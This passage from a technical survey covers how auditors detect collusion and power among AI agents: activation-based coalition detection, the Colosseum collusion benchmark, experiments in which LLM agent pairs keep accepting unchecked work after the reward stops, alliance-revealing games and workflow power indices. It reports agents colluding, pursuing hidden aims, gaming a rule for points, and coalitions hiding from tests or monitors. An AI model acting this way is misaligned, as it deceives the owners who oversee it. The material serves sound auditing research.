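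Berg and colleagues regard this as evidence that the method detects real coupling rather than mere similarity. However, the two tests used different inputs. In the first, all four members of a group received the same randomly chosen target as part of their input, and each pair received another. The networks could not exchange messages or observe one another, and their activations depended only on their input, so any dependence between two agents must have come from the targets they shared. Untrained networks given the same targets would also show some dependence.

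In the second test, the inputs were independent, so the activations had to be independent too, regardless of how the agents were trained. The successful teams from the first test would also have looked unconnected if each member had received its own random target. When the researchers gave the separately trained agents the same inputs, the three false coalitions appeared in the activations too.

The method therefore found which agents were receiving the same information. This can be useful, for example if two agents share a source they shouldn't have, but the method can't distinguish tacit coordination from correlated behaviour.

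Agents in a working system almost always share some input, such as a task description. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examined a system of four agents that pass activations to one another and found that the activations reveal the task and each agent's role almost perfectly. Two agents that work through the same series of tasks would therefore have dependent activations even if neither influenced the other. The problem is worse with copies of one model, which tend to agree by default, because they turn the same input into nearly the same activations.

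An auditor can reduce the problem by holding the shared input fixed and measuring only the dependence that remains. But holding the wrong thing fixed can create dependence. In the exclusive-or example, the two coin tosses are independent, yet they always differ in the rounds where the result is 1. Similarly, in the winning rounds of Riedl's game, high guesses by some agents would go with low guesses by others even if all ten had guessed at random.

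### Four names in one model

In their language-model test, Berg and colleagues used one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, instead of separate agents. The model read sentences about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and the researchers treated its activations at the four names as if they belonged to four agents. When the sentences described two teams, the resulting split of the names matched the teams in all five sets of 200 sentences. When all four people formed one team, it matched an arbitrary pairing in only one of five sets. If the sentences later described new teams, the split changed to match them.

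The split also found the teams when the text didn't mention teams and only described interactions, such as Alice handing a report to Bob while Carol shared data with Dave. But when the text named one set of teams and described people working across them, the split matched the named teams every time. The total mutual information between the four names was similar in these cases, so only the split could show the difference.

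These results show that a model represents who belongs with whom in a text it reads, which is different from forming a coalition. Berg and colleagues make the same distinction and call the test a bridge to systems with several agents. The preference for labels would matter in such a system because, if an owner's instructions assign agents to official teams, the agents' activations might reflect those teams even while some agents work with members of another team.

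Links within each team were only about 9% stronger than links between the teams, although the pattern was very consistent.

### Short records and large groups

Mutual information tends to come out too high in small samples, because random unevenness in the data looks like a pattern. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give an approximate formula for the excess. If two unrelated variables have a and b possible values, all of which can occur together, it is

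(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

for N observations. Berg and colleagues sorted each activation into eight levels and used 150 observations for the trained agents. The formula then gives 49/(300 × 0.693), or about 0.24 bits, for two activations that have nothing to do with each other.

For the language model, with 200 observations, chance alone would produce about 0.18 bits of apparent shared information per pair of names. Across the six pairs, that would account for about two-thirds of the 1.13 total that the researchers measured when everyone was on one team if they used logarithms to base e, or nearly all of it if they used base 2. An excess that is roughly equal for every pair doesn't favour a particular split, but it pushes the ratio of strong to weak links towards 1, which makes real coalitions harder to detect.

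Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* that small samples inflate synergy far more than redundancy, and that the gap widens as the variables take more values. In Riedl's pair test, each agent is either high or low, so a pair has four possible states in one round and four in the next. For agents that toss coins for 20 rounds, the formula gives an excess of 0.34 bits for the pair but only 0.11 for each agent alone, and most of the difference would count as synergy. The excess is larger in shorter games, and over a fifth of Riedl's groups finished before the tenth round.

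Riedl reduces this error with statistical corrections and by subtracting the score of shuffled data, which chance inflates in much the same way. Ince and colleagues add that a test for whether any dependence exists should compare uncorrected figures with a suitable null model, because corrections add noise. But corrections are essential for comparing amounts, such as the synergy of two groups.

Analysing all ten agents together is impractical with any correction. Riedl's pair test would need about 650 rounds to bring the expected excess below 0.01 bits. A test of how all ten agents jointly predict whether the next error is high or low would have 1,024 combinations and need about 74,000 rounds. Riedl and Rosas say a full decomposition is also infeasible for six or more variables because the number of parts grows too fast.

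Researchers study pairs or triples and accept missing coordination that appears only in larger sets. The spectral method uses only pairs. If a third agent followed the exclusive-or rule, choosing 1 when the first two differed and 0 when they matched, every pair of agents would have zero mutual information. The network would have no links, even though any two agents' choices would determine the third's.

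### What dependence leaves open

Riedl's measures need only a record of choices and results, which the owner of a group of agents usually has, while the spectral method needs the activations of every agent. A company that rents its models over the internet normally can't see those activations, and if the agents came from several providers, no single provider could supply them all.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two agents influences the other. Comparing one agent's earlier actions with the other's later ones helps, but an agent may seem to lead because it reacts faster to the same news. Changing one agent's choice and watching how the others respond gives much better evidence, as Tran and Yu did with forced price cuts.

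Neither method distinguishes harmful coordination from harmless coordination. Riedl's agents worked together on an assigned task, but ten sellers keeping prices up could produce the same values. An auditor would have to find out separately who gained and who lost. Berg and colleagues recommend their method only for choosing which groups to inspect more closely, not for detecting collusion or intent.

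Training a detector on examples of collusion doesn't remove this difficulty. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) found that detectors trained on the activations of agents told to collude worked only partly on collusion that arose without instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that in earlier tests every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a detector could have scored well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent had decided to follow it.

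## Teams in which some agents share a hidden aim

When a team of agents works for one owner, the owner can often write down the team's goal. An auditor can then measure how far the team fell short and who gained. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of language models in which some members may be pursuing a goal other than the official one.

### One team, two objectives

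Nakamura and colleagues describe each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls certain decisions, such as which job to take, and a formula gives a score to every possible combination of decisions. The intended objective, Fₙ, is the score that the owner wants the team to maximise. A coalition may have a separate objective, F_c. An agent that gives it a weight of λ behaves as if it were maximising

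(1 − λ)Fₙ + λF_c.

With a λ of 0, the agent is loyal to the team, and with a λ of 1 it ignores the team's goal completely.

Suppose agents A, B and C have to divide up three jobs. The table gives the points each would earn for each job. An agent loses 2 points if another agent takes the same job.

| | Fix a bug | Test | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 1 |

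The intended objective is the total points for all three agents. It reaches its maximum of 17 when A tests, B documents and C fixes the bug. A and B then earn 9 points between them. If their hidden objective is to maximise their combined points, A will instead fix the bug and B will test, which earns them 11. C is left with the documentation and earns 1, so the team's total falls to 12.

The overall regret is the shortfall from the best possible total, 17 − 12 = 5. Each agent also has its own regret, measured much as in the audit of a single seller, with the other agents' jobs held fixed. A and B have no regret. C could have earned 8 − 2 = 6 by fixing the bug as well, so its regret is 5. The coalition advantage is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it, which is 5 here. If the agents divide the jobs as intended, no agent has any regret and the advantage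 is 0.

A weak hidden aim would not show up in these numbers. A and B value the intended division at 17 − 8λ and the selfish one at 12 − λ, so they switch to the selfish one only if λ is above 5/7 (about 0.71).

The selfish division can also arise without a coalition. If the agents choose in turn and each takes the remaining job that earns it the most, A fixes the bug, B tests and C documents. The regrets and the coalition advantage are then the same as before, even though the agents only coordinated badly. Nakamura and colleagues therefore vary the order in which agents act and compare each team with a control team that has no coalition. Language models rarely find the best division even without a coalition, so the control team's result is often a fairer standard than the optimum.

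The auditor still needs the scoring formula, which the researchers had because they designed the tasks. Few companies could say how many points a report is worth if one agent writes it rather than another. The method also assumes that the auditor already knows which agents might be in the coalition.

### Adding a private channel

The experiments used three kinds of task. In the first, named after the project-tracking software Jira, each agent represents an engineer and claims at most one software job. The score rewards completing many jobs, especially urgent ones, and subtracts an amount that depends on each engineer's private skills and spare time. In the second, some agents run hospital departments and schedule patients over a week, while another agent, called the provisioner, moves scarce supplies between hospitals. Each patient who completes treatment adds 1,000 points, minus one for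 every hour it took, and a department that runs out of supplies loses 300. In the third, agents arrange meetings so that as many people as possible can attend. The agents exchange messages first and then act.

Nakamura and colleagues tested for spontaneous collusion by giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel and leaving their instructions unchanged. In other runs, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

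They tested 19 models, running each team ten times with the private channel and ten times without it. With the channel alone, the coalition advantage rose for 11 models, but the collusion score rose by a full point or more for only two. With instructions to maximise joint reward, each measure rose for 15 models.

The models' actions don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that most models have a propensity to collude when they get a private channel. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise by chance in about half of the models, and it would rise in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. Averaged across models, the advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.52 to a rise of 1.19.

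The collusion score rose by 0.51 on average, with a range of 0.35 to 0.71, but much of this increase may be ordinary teamwork. On one of the judging model's scales, a score of 2 means coordination "that could be normal cooperation". In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent privately tells another which job it is claiming and suggests they avoid duplicates, which would be helpful in public too. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel to talk on.

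GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, may be an exception. It had shown a large rise in advantage over 10 pairs of runs, so the researchers extended its test to 50. The rise was then 2.18, with a range of 0.07 to 4.30. They call this finding exploratory because they chose the model for its high first result.

### Talking about collusion and acting on it

Agents' messages don't always match their actions. Nakamura and colleagues call it direct collusion when both indicate a coalition, attempted collusion when agents plan to collude but gain nothing, and hidden collusion when they gain without sending suspicious messages. According to slides by one of the researchers, the judging model missed collusion that was visible in the actions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, and it flagged agents running on two versions of Kimi K2 whose plans had little effect.

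The Kimi agents gained little even when they could choose their jobs before everyone else. They passed up better options that were available, so the other agents had not blocked the plan. Across all 19 models, those whose talk became more collusive were no more likely to gain an advantage. The correlation was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

An auditor who reads messages needs a way to predict which plans the agents will carry out. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, tried this with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and can break their word. Their method extracts possible agreements from the messages, then scores each one by multiplying its strategic value to a player by an estimate of how strongly that player believes the other will honour it. The method generally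 gave high scores to agreements that players kept and low scores to those they broke.

Hidden collusion is harder to find because it may not hurt the team's overall result. In the hospital task, some coalitions had instructions to favour themselves. Those that included the provisioner usually gained an advantage, while overall regret stayed close to an honest team's. An owner who checked only overall regret would have missed the collusion. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful because they had fewer useful actions.

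The hospital experiment shows what a determined coalition can do, but not how often one would form, because the researchers wrote the coalition's instructions and refined them by hand over several rounds. A planted coalition may also be easier to detect than a spontaneous one, or differ from it in other ways. In the Jira task, for example, a coalition of Kimi agents gained a larger advantage when instructed to maximise joint reward than when encouraged to deceive and manipulate.

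Publishing private plans can help even if the auditor doesn't know the optimum. In 40 pairs of runs, a monitoring model read the private channel and reported on the public board any coordination it found. The advantage of coalitions instructed to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42. However, the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which job, so it would also flag harmless planning.

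### Taking away the reward, the partner or the memory

Messages and actions also don't show what keeps a coalition going. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) investigated this by saving the history of each pair of agents once they had started to break a rule together. Cahyono then continued each history several times, changing one thing each time, as Tran and Yu did with their copied markets.

The game comes from earlier work by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two copies of one model, called Alice and Bob, each check a small program for bugs. They describe their work to each other in two messages of up to 200 characters, and each then accepts or rejects the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long and don't fit in the messages, so an agent can follow the rules only by rejecting. But an agent earns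 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other's work was correct, and accepting usually earns those points.

When pairs received no rewards, the two agents never both accepted. With rewards, many pairs began to do so within ten rounds. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both agents had accepted in two rounds, and saved the histories of 15 colluding pairs for each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In nine of the 45 histories, the agents had explicitly agreed in their messages to accept. In the others, at least one agent had relaxed the rule without such an agreement.

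The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
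| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |

The reward started the behaviour, but most pairs continued without it. Even an audit message that named the violation reliably stopped it only with GPT-6-Luna. Wiping both memories always stopped it, but deleting part of the record often didn't, and which part mattered depended on the model.

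The agents may have kept accepting out of habit. To test this, Cahyono took histories from before the first round in which both agents accepted, when most of their verdicts had been rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. Each model then accepted in at least 29 of its first 30 verdicts, so the agents were not simply repeating their earlier verdicts. But this test gave them a new rule to follow, whereas the rule stayed the same when the reward stopped. Their records at that point also still contained rounds in which accepting had earned points.

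A small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna pairs suggests that remembering those rewarded rounds kept the pairs accepting together. After the reward stopped, pairs with their full history accepted together in 72% of rounds. Pairs that could remember only the last five rounds did so in 24% of the first five rounds and in none of the next five, when they could no longer remember any rewarded rounds.

### What a new partner changes

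Replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding when there was no reward, because the newcomer always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

This makes the saved pairs look less like coalitions. An agent that accepts 99% of the time while its partner always rejects is hardly adjusting to its partner. DeepSeek's earlier joint acceptances may have become two separate habits with a shared origin, which is correlated behaviour. The GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents adjusted somewhat, since they had accepted 88% and 100% of the time with their old partners.

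If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. The pair was colluding again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when Cahyono replaced both agents. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always resumed colluding within five rounds, even with two new agents. When the newcomer was a different model, the pair still began to collude again in 69 of 90 runs.

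Pricing programs that learn to collude with one rival can stop colluding when they face another. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning programs in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, then matched them with rivals they had not trained with. Collusion consistently broke down, and the programs charged roughly the one-shot Nash price. Collusion returned only if the programs resumed learning, and this took many rounds.

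A Q-learning program can learn a strategy that depends heavily on how one particular rival responds. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let programs see only their own past price, the programs in some markets still colluded after a change of rival, because they had to learn simpler patterns. A language model's record can contain a lesson that applies to any partner, such as "a summary is good enough evidence."

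But this compares a market with a code-checking game, so the task may explain part of the difference. Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment in a market with two GPT-6-Luna sellers. In the three markets where they colluded, both firms' prices stayed in the collusive range for all 30 later periods. After Cahyono replaced one seller, both prices were in that range in only 9 of 30 periods. But the new sellers opened above the monopoly price, so the replacement ended collusion by making prices worse for customers. The test had no competitive starting point for comparison, and Cahyono didn't use it for the main results.

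The behaviour was sometimes less persistent in a similar game. When GPT-6-Luna agents answered questions from a database instead of checking code, they accepted together in only 1 of 25 rounds after a notice that the reward had stopped. The main results may also overstate persistence because they include only pairs that began colluding within ten rounds.

Cahyono recommends removing the cause, which in this game was a rule that nobody could follow. In another set of runs, the agents could send complete logs, and they checked the work properly. Bob's work contained a planted fault, and Alice accepted it in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna or DeepSeek and in two of 45 with Gemini. The runs don't show whether the agents would accept summaries again if the message limit returned.

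### Games that reveal who is allied

Cahyono knew which agents had colluded. An auditor who doesn't know can put the agents in situations where allies and strangers would act differently. Xu, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, design such situations as games. They assume that each agent belongs to exactly one coalition, possibly with no other members, and that each coalition maximises its members' total points. Their method needs no access to a model's internals, unlike a method that infers coalitions from activations.

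The basic test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, X and Y, each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives X's points first and then Y's.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| X defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If X and Y are strangers, each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. If they are allies, they try to maximize their combined payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so both cooperate. The auditor sets "defect" as the default choice for both agents and checks whether either changes it.

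Testing every pair of n agents takes n(n − 1)/2 games, or 4,950 for 100 agents. Xu and colleagues reduce this by having one agent play the same game with a group of others at once and adding up the points. Some player departs from the default exactly when the group includes at least one ally of the first agent. If that happens, the auditor repeats the game with half of the group. With 16 candidates, four more games are enough to find an ally.

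This procedure needs at most n log₂ n + 3n games, or about 960 for 100 agents. For fewer than 15 agents, testing every pair guarantees a total at least as low. When n is large, no method that gets one yes-or-no answer per game can do much better, because each answer gives at most one bit of information and the auditor has to distinguish every possible way of dividing the agents into coalitions. For 100 agents there are about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways, so the auditor needs at least 385 games. As n grows, this minimum also approaches n log₂ n.

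Few auditors can make agents play invented games, but an auctioneer can test for coalitions by setting a minimum price for each bidder. Suppose an item is worth €100 to one bidder and €80 to the next. The auctioneer sets the minimum at €100 for the first bidder, who then gains nothing by winning, and at €80 for a group of other bidders. If the first bidder has an ally in that group, the ally can buy the item for €80 and pass it on, and the coalition gains €20. Otherwise, nobody gains by bidding anything but their true value. Xu and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 bidders in randomly chosen coalitions. In half of the simulations, about 16,000 auctions were enough to identify every coalition. The method requires the auctioneer to know what each item is worth to each bidder, which real auctioneers can only estimate.

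The proofs assume that agents work out their best choice correctly and don't realise that someone is testing them. Xu and colleagues leave cases where these assumptions fail to future work. With language models, the test could detect alliances that don't exist or miss ones that do. An agent that cooperates with everyone would appear to be allied with everyone, and two copies of one model might cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. An auditor should therefore also run the same games with copies of the agents that have no shared history. A coalition that recognised the test could hide its alliance by defecting on purpose, losing only a few points.

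Xu, Feng and Fang (2024), in *Deviate or Not*, study an auditor who can see which agents departed from the default. They use a simpler game in which one agent can give up 1 point so that another gains 2, which it would do only for an ally. Because many agents can play at once and each gives a separate answer, log₂ n + 2 rounds are enough, or eight for 100 agents.

Cahyono ran a similar test on colluding GPT-6-Luna pairs. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and said the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. A lie would have saved the partner 10 points without losing the agent any, so allies who cared about their combined points would have lied. All 60 answers were honest, although the agents had accepted without the log in 50 of their 60 verdicts in the same rounds. A test of whether agents care about their combined points would probably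 class these agents as strangers, even though they regularly broke a rule together. They may also have been honest because they were reluctant to lie, which the test can't distinguish from indifference to the partner.

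## Which agent holds power in a workflow

An agent can have power over a team's work without allies if no other agent can do its part. The owner of a workflow often knows which agents can perform each step and can use that list to calculate how much the outcome depends on each agent. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues applied four measures of this dependence to the same small workflows and found that the measures often differ on which agent is most powerful.

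### Steps, tokens and capable agents

The study models a workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token represents a piece of work, and a place represents a stage the work has reached. A step can happen once every place leading into it has a token. The step then removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. A separate list records which agents can perform each step.

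Suppose an insurer uses three agents to settle claims. Any of them can open a claim, which creates one token for the photos of the damage and another for the policy. Either agent 1 or agent 2 can assess the photos, but only agent 3 can check the policy. Once both checks are finished, any agent can issue the decision. Marino and colleagues tested a forked workflow with this structure, though not in an insurance setting.

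A coalition is winning if it can complete the work, which requires at least one member capable of each step. Agents 1 and 3 can settle a claim together, as can agents 2 and 3, or all three. Agents 1 and 2 can't, because neither can check the policy.

### Two indices from voting theory

The Shapley-Shubik index is based on a model in which agents join a coalition one at a time in random order. The pivotal agent is the one whose arrival turns the coalition into a winning one.

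| Order of joining | Pivotal agent |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Agent 3 is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its index is 2/3. Agents 1 and 2 are pivotal in one order each and get 1/6. The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of agents and the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include agent *i*. |S| is the number of members of S, and v is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent *i*.

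The Banzhaf index simply counts the coalitions that an agent turns from losing to winning:

βᵢ = Σ_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Adding agent 3 makes three coalitions able to finish the workflow: agent 1 alone, agent 2 alone, and the two together. Adding agent 1 makes the difference only for agent 3 alone, because agents 2 and 3 can already finish without it, and the same is true of agent 2. Dividing each agent's count by the total of five gives a share of 0.2 each for agents 1 and 2, and 0.6 for agent 3.

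The two indices differ only in how they weight coalitions. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes this weighting as an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant. Banzhaf's equal weights would be right if each agent were available half of the time, but most companies expect their software to be available more often. If each of the insurer's agents works 99% of the time, independently of the others, agent 3 is decisive whenever agent 1 or 2 is working, or 99.99% of the time. Agent 1 is decisive only when agent 3 is working and agent 2 isn't, which is about 1% of the time. Agent 3 is then about 100 times as likely to be decisive as agent 1, although its Shapley-Shubik index is only four times as high and its Banzhaf share only three times as high.

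Shares can also fail to show whether a team depends on any single agent. In a team of three, both indices give each agent 1/3 if every agent can do every step, and also if each agent is the only one that can do some step. Losing one agent changes nothing in the first case but stops all work in the second. The simplest measure in Naudot and colleagues' guide shows this difference by subtracting what the team can achieve without an agent from what the full team can achieve. It gives every agent 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. For the insurer, it gives 1 for agent 3 and 0 for agents 1 and 2, even though losing both of them would stop the work.

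### Two measures of position

The other two measures depend on where an agent's steps come in the workflow. Usability reflects how much of the work an agent could do. If m(t) agents can perform step t, each of them gets 1/m(t) for it. An agent's score is

U(a) = average over runs of (1/L) Σ_t 1/m(t),

where the sum covers the steps in a run that the agent can perform and L is the length of the run. The formula in the paper leaves out the division by L, but the published scores for simple sequences require it. They also require counting runs that stop partway.

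The Gatekeeper index reflects how many later steps an agent's own steps give access to. One step dominates another if every path from the start to the second step passes through the first. The closest such step is the immediate dominator. The score is

G(a) = average over runs of Σ_t d(t) / (|T| × m(t)),

where d(t) is the number of steps whose immediate dominator is t, and |T| is the number of steps in the workflow. The published scores are scaled to add up to 1.

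In the insurer's workflow, opening the claim is the immediate dominator of all three later steps, and none of those steps dominates any other. All three agents can open a claim, so each scores 1/3. Agent 3's power over the policy check doesn't count towards its score because the definition treats the two branches as alternative routes. One path to the decision goes through the photo check and another through the policy check, so neither check dominates the decision. But the workflow needs a token from each branch before the decision can be made, so agent 3 can hold it up.

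Marino and colleagues also tested three workflows, each with three consecutive steps. In the first, every agent could do every step. In the second, the bottleneck, only agent 1 could do the last step. In the third, the funnel, all three agents could do the first step, agents 1 and 2 the second, and only agent 1 the last. The table gives the scores of agents 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Workflow | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf |
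|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can do everything | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Bottleneck | 0.41, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Funnel | 0.45, 0.34, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fork | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 |

The Gatekeeper index doesn't detect the bottleneck at the last step because no steps follow it. The voting indices do, but Marino and colleagues object that these indices can't distinguish a sudden concentration of power from a gradual one.

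Agents 2 and 3 score zero because agent 1 can do all three steps alone, so no coalition needs them. Suppose instead that agent 1 could do only the last step, and agents 2 and 3 could each do the first two. Agent 1 would still be indispensable, but it would need a partner, so the Shapley-Shubik scores would be 2/3 for agent 1 and 1/6 each for agents 2 and 3.

### Attackers and defenders in table football

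The next test was a simplified game of table football. The ball starts with a defender and has to pass through midfield to an attacker, who can shoot. Passes only go forward and are more likely to succeed when the next zone has more players. With two defenders, five midfielders and three attackers (a 2-5-3 formation), the first pass succeeds 50% of the time, and the second pass and the shot each succeed 30% of the time. About 4.5% of attacks therefore end in a goal. Because success is uncertain, the value of a coalition in this test is its probability of scoring.

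| Formation | Each defender | Each midfielder | Each attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-4-2 | 0.052 | 0.086 | 0.224 |
| 2-5-3 | 0.165 | 0.060 | 0.123 |
| 4-4-4 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.099 |

These are Shapley-Shubik scores, and the Banzhaf shares are similar. Marino and colleagues conclude from the voting indices that attackers are the bottleneck, which is true in 4-4-2. But in 2-5-3, each defender scores higher than each attacker. Scarcity explains much of this, since a player counts for more when few others can do the same job. In a 4-4-4 formation, which is illegal but makes all three roles equally common, defenders score lowest. This is probably because any one defender can start an attack, while each additional midfielder or attacker makes a pass more likely to succeed.

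Usability ranks defenders highest in every formation. With one player in each zone, the defender scores 0.61, the midfielder 0.28 and the attacker 0.11. These scores differ only because Usability counts unfinished attacks. A complete attack has exactly one action in each zone, so each player would score 1/3 if only complete attacks counted. The Gatekeeper index gives attackers zero in every formation because no step follows a shot, although a team can't score a goal without a shot.

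Marino and colleagues then added a second team that could intercept passes. They report that power shifts towards midfield if the opponent's formation is at least as defensive as the team's own. But in their results, midfielders in a 4-3-3 formation become more powerful than their attackers in every match, including one against a team with only two defenders. Having any opponent may matter more than how defensive it is. Usability scores did not change, because the measure ignores the probability that a step succeeds.

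### Five traders in a line

An auditor without a list of what each agent can do might look at which agents are connected. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues explain in *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) that centrality measures use only these connections. Degree is an agent's number of direct links. Closeness is higher when an agent needs fewer steps to reach all the others. Betweenness reflects how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with agents that are themselves central.

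Suppose five traders, A to E, stand in a line. Each can trade only with their neighbours and can make one deal per round. C, in the middle, lies between four pairs of traders, while B and D lie between three each. C also has the shortest total distance to the others, six steps compared with seven for B and D.

Yet B and D are in the stronger position, as *A theory on power in networks* (Bozzo and Franceschet, 2015) argues. A can trade only with B, so B can always get a good deal from A, and C has to offer B something comparable. D has the same advantage because E can trade only with D. C has two possible partners, but neither of them needs C. The argument goes back to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who wrote in 1962 that one person's power over another lies in the other's dependence, and that having alternatives reduces this dependence.

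Cook, Emerson and colleagues tested this in 1983 with a network of the same shape. According to *Power and Centrality in Social Exchange* (Park and Vasilescu, 2024), 100 students took part, each network played 27 rounds, and participants knew only their own possible partners. Neighbours could agree on how to split 24 points. A and E could also trade with each other, but had only 8 points to split. A could expect about 4 points from E, so it should have accepted any better offer from B. In theory, B could therefore demand up to 20.

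The students in positions B and D got more than half the points, but far fewer than 20. *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) reports that they earned an average of 15.43 points in deals with the ends and 13.97 in deals with the middle. In computer simulations of the same network, those positions earned 17.94 and 16.96.

Bonacich proposed a measure that covers both central and bargaining power:

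cᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ (α + β cⱼ),

where Rᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise, and α only sets the scale. If β is positive, an agent gains from having well-connected partners. If β is negative, it loses, because such partners have other options. With α set to 1, the scores for the five traders are:

| β | A and E | B and D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.46 | 6.15 | 6.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
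| −0.4 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 0.77 |

The network is the same in all three rows, so an auditor can't tell which agent is strongest from a map of connections alone. The auditor also has to know whether using one link prevents the use of another. An agent that forwards a report to one colleague can still forward it to a second, so a positive β is reasonable in that case. If agents compete for a supplier that can accept only one job, a negative β fits better.

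Exchange experiments show which positions are strong more reliably than how much those positions earn. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), in *Social Exchange Networks*, describe a comparison of ten theories in which a later version of Emerson's theory ranked ninth. They also report an experiment in which two weak traders could join forces against a stronger one. Many did, and they split the profits almost equally with the stronger trader. A strong position may therefore give an agent little advantage if the weaker agents can form a coalition.

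Centrality can mislead even when the links carry only information. *Middlemen and Contestation in Directed Networks* (2016) examined who asked whom for advice among 21 managers at one firm. It found that the manager with the highest betweenness was not a middleman, so the others could get information without going through that person. The most powerful middleman had lower betweenness than at least two colleagues.

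### Coordinators in name only

The AI agent that sends the most messages may be the one its team needs least. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports on 1,902 runs in which teams of Claude agents wrote small Python programs. One task divided a specification into four parts, so in teams of eight, four agents held no part. These four sent 62% of all messages, an average of 13.7 each compared with 8.4 for the others, because they had to ask for every part. A ranking by messages sent would put them first, although the team could have completed the specification without them.

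Destefanis and Aste conclude that naming an agent as leader does not make it one. In some runs, they told one agent in its instructions that it was the coordinator. They then looked for a communication hub by filtering out every channel that didn't carry a disproportionate share of an agent's messages. In teams of eight, none of the 1,170 channels remained in the task with the divided specification, and only 2 of 1,077 remained in a second task, in which each agent wrote consecutive steps of a program.

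This filter is demanding, however. In its standard form, and at the threshold the researchers used, a channel stands out for an agent with seven partners only if it carries at least about 39% of that agent's traffic. No channel would stand out if a coordinator exchanged the same number of messages with each of seven agents that talked to no one else. The result is strong evidence against a single dominant channel, but weaker evidence against a coordinator that talks to everybody.

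Naming a coordinator didn't reliably help teams succeed either, even when two agents held contradictory rules and someone had to decide between them. Agents in the main runs had been able to read the hidden tests that graded their work, so the researchers repeated the key conditions without this access. In the repeated runs, teams of eight did equally well with and without a coordinator. Being named coordinator gave an agent no new abilities or permissions, so it would not change any of Marino and colleagues' four scores, but a rule that only the coordinator could hand out jobs would change at least one.

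### Which coalitions are likely

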